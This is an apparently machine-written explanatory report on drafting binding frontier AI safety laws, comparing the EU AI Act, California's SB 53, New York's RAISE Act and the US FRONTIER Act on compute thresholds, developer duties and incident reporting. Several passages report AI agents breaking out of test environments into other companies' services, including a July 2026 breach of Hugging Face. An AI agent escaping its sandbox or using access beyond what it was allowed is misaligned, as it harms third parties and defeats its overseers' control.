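# Drafting binding safety laws for frontier AI under international legal constraints

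## What is a frontier AI safety law, and which international rules touch it?

A frontier AI safety law is a statute that places duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because such models could cause harm on a very large scale. It applies to the model and its developer however customers use the model, whereas most other AI regulation covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit.

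Legislators differ on which harms count. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) has a broad list: cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and also the harmful manipulation of people and dangers to their fundamental rights. The main federal bill in the United States, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, its "catastrophic risk" starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's authors.)

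The governments that write these laws also have obligations to other governments, and most of the companies they want to regulate are foreign or sell mostly abroad.

### Models, weights and access

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the top of that class. Most legislators identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The EU Act also includes a relative test. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve.

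Training starts from a network containing billions of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the output comes slightly closer to the target. The trained weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone who has those files and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training, so the files contain nearly everything the developer paid for. That is why the FRONTIER Act classifies theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody has yet misused them.

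A developer can sell remote access to a model and keep the files. The customer sends a request over the internet to servers the developer controls, the model runs there, and only the answer goes back. Engineers call the connection an API (application programming interface). This lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault or switch the model off for everybody at once.

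A developer that publishes the weights gives all of that up. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass on copies. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, when a developer puts its weights on a cloud company's servers in another country, the weights cross a border, but the public still has only remote access.

The EU AI Act defines "making available on the market" as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. This includes paid subscriptions and can include free downloads. The Act's remedies are harder to apply to downloads. It defines the "recall" of an AI system (the product built on a model) as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do this to a service on its own servers but not to files on thousands of private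 machines. A duty meant to work for open weights therefore has to apply before publication. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in the country's rules.

### Few developers, users everywhere

Very few companies train models of this kind. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" at the top, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The British committee said that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, both closed and open. It singled out Chinese developers' open-weight models as cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control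 after release. For almost any other country, then, a frontier law has to bind developers abroad to protect people at home. The United States can regulate its own developers, but a purely domestic rule does nothing about a Chinese model that an American downloads.

The committee's description of the foreign firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach" seems too strong. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model on its market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Britain could pass similar rules, but it could not send inspectors into an office in San Francisco without American consent.

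Even with a statute in place, a regulator can struggle to oversee companies based abroad. In early November 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and into other companies' services. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, she said, and wanted to know which incidents had happened in Europe. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, so the border accounts for only part of the problem.

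### The laws and bills in December 2026

| Law or bill | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Chapter V | European Union | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 |
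| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States, federal | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not passed |
| None | United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill before Parliament |

An EU regulation can enter into force long before its duties apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, began to apply a year later, but without the article on fines, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out. The European Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

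In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software. Chapter V kept its dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, although press coverage often describes the whole law as delayed. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, takes the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have their documents ready and a representative in place. His firm represents such providers, so he has seen the process at first hand but also has a commercial interest in the subject.

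South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general framework for the whole industry that includes safety duties for the largest models. The American state statutes are closer to pure frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing such obligations, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets.

That clause may not last. The bill had five original cosponsors in July and 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its drafters no longer agree on the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only less stringent state laws, and that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. H.R. 9925 will lapse if it has not passed when this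 Congress ends in early January 2027, so it is best read as an example of how such a law could be drafted. More drastic proposals compete with it, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

The United Kingdom had no frontier AI bill in September 2026, and the government's promises of action that autumn did not include one. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said "We will legislate wherever necessary", in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In November, a House of Commons select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a new regulator that could pause training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Prime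 Minister Andy Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" on 30 November, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no such bill. The only bill it promises is on the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT contractors.

### Four kinds of international rule

Limits on jurisdiction come mostly from customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as legally required. Lawyers distinguish the authority to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the authority to compel obedience (enforcement jurisdiction). A state may often make rules for conduct abroad if it has a genuine link to that conduct, but it generally may not exercise police or inspection powers on another state's soil without that state's consent. Drafters choose which link a law relies on. The EU Act relies on the Union market, since "placing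 on the market" means first making a model available there. The FRONTIER Act relies on the training of a frontier model by an entity that operates in "interstate or foreign commerce", and no sale is necessary.

Trade agreements restrict how a government may treat foreign goods, services and suppliers. The broadest are those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and many countries have added regional or bilateral deals with chapters on digital trade. These agreements generally forbid discrimination against foreigners, as well as some unnecessary barriers to trade. Some newer ones also protect source code, and most contain exceptions for aims such as public safety and national security. The agreements sort trade into goods and services, and a frontier model does not fit neatly into either category. Remote access to a model looks like a service, but governments have never settled whether a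 downloaded file is a good or a service.

Export-control arrangements cover what leaves a country. The best known for civilian technology with military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists of sensitive items and then control them under their own national laws. These lists developed around items that cross borders, but remote access lets a foreigner benefit from an item that stays where it is. The United States has already faced this problem with chips. On 16 November 2026, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese AI developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. A model offered through an API raises the same question, because foreigners can use it without receiving its weights.

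Few treaties deal specifically with AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms that leave each state wide discretion over how to comply, and it has no special rules for frontier models. More agreements may follow. The British committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, and Burnham wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. An agreement without the United States would leave out the home country of many of the most important AI companies.

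### Binding law, political commitments and the courts

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Signing a treaty usually does not oblige a state to carry it out, and most important treaties also require ratification. A political commitment can look very similar on paper, but the governments do not intend to create legal obligations. A government that breaks one loses reputation and goodwill, but no tribunal can find it in breach. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political commitment, even though it contains detailed lists. A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. "Convention" normally signals one, but a "compact" could be either, and nobody can say which the Manchester Compact would be until a text exists.

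The same distinction applies to domestic policy. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation to test frontier models. The committee complained that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

A treaty binds the state, but a company often cannot rely on it in court. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the 1994 act that implements the WTO agreements bars everyone except the federal government from basing a claim or defence on them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Portugal v Council* (1999) that it does not, in principle, review EU legislation against WTO rules. It makes an exception where the legislation was meant to implement a particular WTO obligation or refers expressly to particular WTO provisions.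 A drafter who cites a trade agreement in a law may therefore give companies an argument they would otherwise lack.

A developer that believes a foreign safety law breaks a trade agreement must therefore usually persuade its own government to bring the case, and that government may have other priorities. Investment treaties are the main alternative, because many of them let a foreign investor take the host state to arbitration, generally for compensation. However, a firm that serves a country only over the internet may have no investment there to protect.

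Treaties also affect domestic courts indirectly. Judges in all three systems tend to interpret an ambiguous statute consistently with the state's international obligations, so they can read vague wording in a safety law more narrowly than its drafters intended.

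## Which developers and models does the law cover?

Judges may read a vague phrase such as "the most capable AI models" narrowly. Legislators have therefore defined coverage mainly by how much computing power was used to build a model and, in the American laws, how much money its developer earns or spends.

### The compute tests

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

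Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training compute before the main training run starts, since developers have to reserve chips in advance anyway. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

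The provider may argue in its notification that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the Commission treats them only as a way to fulfil the duties. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission should weigh, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

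The American laws set the threshold ten times higher and have neither correction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, cover foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold. The federal bill also defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised model for designing proteins would probably fall outside that definition, however much computing was used to train it.

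The federal definition is weaker than California's early in a training run. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer "has used, or intends to use". The FRONTIER Act covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer two weeks into a huge run could therefore argue that no frontier model exists yet. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave "initiated" with very little meaning, but a few more words in the definition would have removed the doubt.

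South Korea also starts at 10²⁶, partly because its government looked at the American figure. Computing power is only one of its conditions. According to the US International Trade Administration, the others include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A system must meet all of the conditions together, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. (ZwillGen gives the threshold in operations "per second", a common slip. The laws count the total number of operations, however fast the chips perform them.)

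In January 2026, the Korean government believed that no existing model qualified, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. That is surprising if compute is the main hurdle, because the research institute Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 was trained with well over 10²⁶ operations. Either the law's other conditions exclude many models or the government did not rely on outside estimates.

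### A worked example

A developer can estimate training compute from two figures it knows before it begins. For a standard ("dense") language model, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. The network performs about two operations per parameter as each token passes forward through it, and about four more as the algorithm works backwards to adjust the weights.

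| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (US laws, South Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The guidelines also allow developers to calculate training compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieve. With 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that achieve 40% of this speed, a developer would take about 69 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model and nearly a year to train the 500-billion-parameter model.

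The smallest model may be above the EU threshold, although the table shows it below. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a reported figure of 9 × 10²⁴ could really be 1.17 × 10²⁵. Further training could also push the model over the threshold, so under the guidelines, providers below it should keep monitoring their compute.

### Fine-tuning and models built on other models

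After the first long training run, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards good results. The Commission counts the computing used for this later training towards the same total, even after release. It also counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers.

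In the EU, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels. A company that reaches them takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new model.

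The FRONTIER Act has no such fraction. Its total "includes computing for the original training run" and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it, the Act leaves unclear whether the original run counts towards the start-up's total. The definition of a frontier developer suggests that the company must have used that much computing itself, but the definition of a frontier model can be read the other way. The EU's rule is clearer, and Congress could adopt it by adding a sentence.

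### Size tiers

The EU's systemic-risk category has no revenue test, so a small company that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is in the same category as Google. The California and New York laws also have a revenue test, which defines a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Under California's law, a smaller frontier developer must still publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to write and publish a full safety framework.

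The federal bill's authors began with a similar test. Their June 2026 discussion draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By July they had replaced it with two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test that a developer must both meet over the preceding 36 months. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the duties that come with each tier:

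| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

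Spending matters more than revenue in the middle tier. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's figure. The tier would therefore include a heavily funded laboratory that has just started selling its product, while California would treat the same laboratory as small. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside the tier, even if it had spent $5 billion on training.

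A laboratory with little revenue of its own would still be covered if a rich affiliate's revenue counted, but the federal bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal wording leaves out the most obvious case, a parent company that owns the laboratory directly.

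Developers in the lowest tier are exempt from the framework, audit and registration requirements, while those in the middle tier are exempt only from the requirement for an independent verification organisation. Neither tier contains many small businesses in the ordinary sense, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the example above, which costs roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Size is still an imperfect guide to danger, since a company with modest revenue can train a dangerous model.

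### Open-weight models

The EU treats openly released models more leniently if they fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Their providers do not have to draw up technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

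The exemption requires an open licence. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid platform.

The open-source exception does not apply to a model with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of the 200-billion-parameter model above has the same duties as one that sells remote access to it. The FRONTIER Act's definitions contain no open-source exception either. Making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment. The bill also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that first sells remote access and later publishes the weights would have to assess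 the risk again.

Open weights weaken the EU's power to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A provider's duties under a designation begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then the weights may already be online. Under the American revenue tests, an independent developer that gives its models away may stay in a lower tier for years, because downloads bring in no money.

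### Who can change the thresholds

Chips and training methods improve quickly, so a fixed threshold soon covers different models from the ones legislators intended. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the EU thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission adopts under powers in the original law, and the European Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission can raise the thresholds, lower them or add other indicators, such as benchmarks.

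The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Under the bill's criteria, each threshold should include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary should consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. The sponsors may have wanted to prevent a regulator from expanding its own authority, but the Under Secretary cannot follow the criteria when they support a lower threshold.

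Other drafters give the legislature more control over changes to the definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes every year from 2027. South Korea, by contrast, put its figure in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without the legislature. The draft decree left some of the other criteria to a public notice, as Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes, and notices are even easier to change.

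The Commission has wide power to change the EU threshold, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

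### How well does compute track capability?

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and argues for oversight based on performance. The Commission itself describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Some press coverage obscures the issue. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the FRONTIER Act would set obligations "according to what a system can do", but the bill's definition of a frontier model has no capability test beyond generality.

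The best-known counterexample is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek itself reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, but it also published the weights, so others could test the model. R1 builds on an earlier model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1's additional training would have to be implausibly large to reach the American threshold.

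A company's newer models can also take less compute to train than its older ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. This is partly because recent models use more compute on each answer, working through a problem at length before they reply. None of the thresholds in these laws include the compute used to produce answers.

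Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Some of the larger model's ability carries over to the smaller one. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private outputs for distillation, but not the much greater amount used to train the larger model. A capable distilled model can therefore stay well below the 10²⁵ threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from frontier models, which gives drafters a precedent for closing the gap.

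These objections are serious, but the alternatives also have problems. Nobody can run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet, and some duties are useful only if they start early, such as protecting weights from theft from the first weeks of training. Compute can be estimated before training starts, and an inspector can check it against chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills. The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the capability, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard.

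Compute therefore works better for deciding which developers must identify themselves to regulators than for deciding which models are dangerous. The EU's design fits this, since a provider can contest its classification and the Commission can add models below the threshold. A 10²⁶ threshold with no exceptions and no way to cover models below it is simpler and gives companies more certainty, but it will miss more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act could keep its threshold and still give the Under Secretary a narrow power to designate individual models.

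### Neutral numbers and foreign firms

A threshold based on training operations applies regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. This appeals to drafters who must comply with trade rules against discrimination, because a law that covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is easier to defend than one that names American or Chinese companies.

The effects can still be very uneven. When the EU rules were about to start, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of affected companies. Four of the five are American. This need not be protectionism, since American companies train most of the largest models. Changing a threshold could look more protectionist. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. If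 the Commission chose a number just above the largest European model, the wording would still be neutral, but a foreign government would have evidence that the EU had picked the number to protect its own companies.

Very few advanced models could meet South Korea's technical threshold, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, and the first to do so will probably be foreign.

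In the United States, a 10²⁶ threshold mainly affects domestic companies. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so developers there have a strong reason to train with less computing power. A Chinese model could come close to the American frontier and stay below the threshold, while its American competitors would have to publish frameworks and pay for audits.

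## What does the law make developers do?

These laws broadly require the frontier developers they cover to test their models, publish a report with each release, protect the weights, tell the authorities about serious incidents and write down how they manage the worst risks. Some developers must also admit outside auditors. The duties are similar everywhere, partly because American legislators have copied from each other, but the wording determines whether a duty is strict or requires almost nothing.

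### Plans, minimum requirements and outcomes

A legislator who wants to prevent the theft of model weights has three main options. She can require each developer to publish a security plan and follow it. She can have a regulator list the controls that every plan must contain. Or she can require adequate security and leave a regulator, a court or an outside assessor to decide what is adequate.

A duty to follow one's own plan is easy to check, but it requires little if the plan is weak. Minimum requirements rule out the weakest plans, although the regulator must keep those requirements up to date and may know less than the companies do. An outcome duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law passed, but a developer may find out only afterwards whether it has complied.

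California's SB 53 relies on developers' own plans. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, went further by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to SB 53.

The EU AI Act states its main safety duties as outcomes. Article 53 deals mostly with documentation and applies to general-purpose models of any size. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

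The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the Act. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission is likely to measure those methods against the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

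The FRONTIER Act uses all three kinds of duty. As introduced, it doesn't connect them very well.

### Which disasters count

Most of the American duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term limits everything else. In the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

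- It provides help, not otherwise publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year would fall outside this definition, because the deaths did not come from a single incident. A hospital software error that killed 100 patients would probably fall outside it too, since ordinary malfunctions are not on the list. California uses the same numbers and a similar list, but its weapons item refers to expert-level help and leaves out cyber weapons.

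The EU's concept of systemic risk has no minimum number of victims and includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The US FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement for harmful manipulation, so a developer whose model could manipulate millions of voters would have to assess that risk under the Code but not under the Act.

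The bill also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, as long as they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model". Without that condition, any developer could claim that its model added nothing because a careless competitor's model already provided the same information. The weapons item lacks this condition, so a developer could argue that its model's help with a weapon doesn't count because similar help is "publicly available" from a Chinese model that is free to download. Congress could close this gap by repeating the phrase in the weapons item.

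### The safety framework

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for all its frontier models. In it, the developer must explain how it sets risk thresholds, assesses its models against them, uses outside assessors, secures weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. California requires a framework that covers nearly the same topics.

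The bill requires "information relating to how" the developer does these things, but section 4, which contains the duty, sets no standard for how cautious the thresholds must be. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release only if it can design a new pathogen without human help, and its latest model can guide a trained biologist through most of the work. The developer could release that model and still comply with its framework.

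Minimum requirements should prevent this. Section 3 gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue them and requires a yearly review. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes frameworks as conforming to these requirements. But section 4 of the bill never mentions them, and its fines apply to violations of "this section". A developer could therefore argue that it can't be fined for a framework that falls below the minimum. The government could reasonably reply that minimum requirements that bind nobody would be pointless, but a cross-reference in section 4 would avoid the dispute.

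The Code also lets each signatory define what risk it will accept. Unlike the American laws, however, it requires the signatory to justify its criteria, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary. The American laws depend more on publication, so that journalists, researchers and competitors can compare what each company has promised.

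### Tests and release reports

Article 55 directly requires model evaluation. The tests must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The Code adds independent outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. For American developers the requirement is indirect, since they must describe their assessments in the framework and then carry them out as described.

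The transparency report is the only publication that the FRONTIER Act requires from even the smallest frontier developers. Developers must publish it before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. It must include the model's supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment under the developer's framework. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so they may have no results to report.

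A developer can black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes if it explains why and sends the Under Secretary a complete copy. If it supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, it can postpone publishing the report but must still send it to the Under Secretary by the time it supplies the model. In the EU, the main report on a new model goes to the AI Office, and the Code requires a public summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

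The federal bill prohibits knowingly false statements in the transparency report but not in the framework, which contains the developer's most important promises. California's law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk generally, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. Congress would do better to copy California's version.

### Stolen weights and other incidents

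The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. The Code specifies which attackers a signatory should be able to stop, including outside groups without state backing and its own insiders. The FRONTIER Act requires only that the framework explain how the developer protects "nonpublic model weights", so weights the developer has published need no protection.

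The laws differ more over what happens after a theft. Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, unauthorised access counts only if it results in death or injury, so the state may not learn of a theft until someone has used the model to hurt people.

A rival federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. They would have 15 days to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

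| Law or bill | Ordinary deadline | Urgent or more serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | |
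| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | |

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may learn of an incident late, and the bill sets no minimum standard of monitoring that would prevent this. The reports would be confidential, but from 2028 Congress would receive an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

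The definitions of an incident matter at least as much as the deadlines. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, may not cover it, because the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others. The FRONTIER Act excludes tests only for incidents in which a model deceives its developer. It also lists "loss of control" without defining it or exempting tests, so the breach would probably qualify. California's version counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

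### Models used only inside the company

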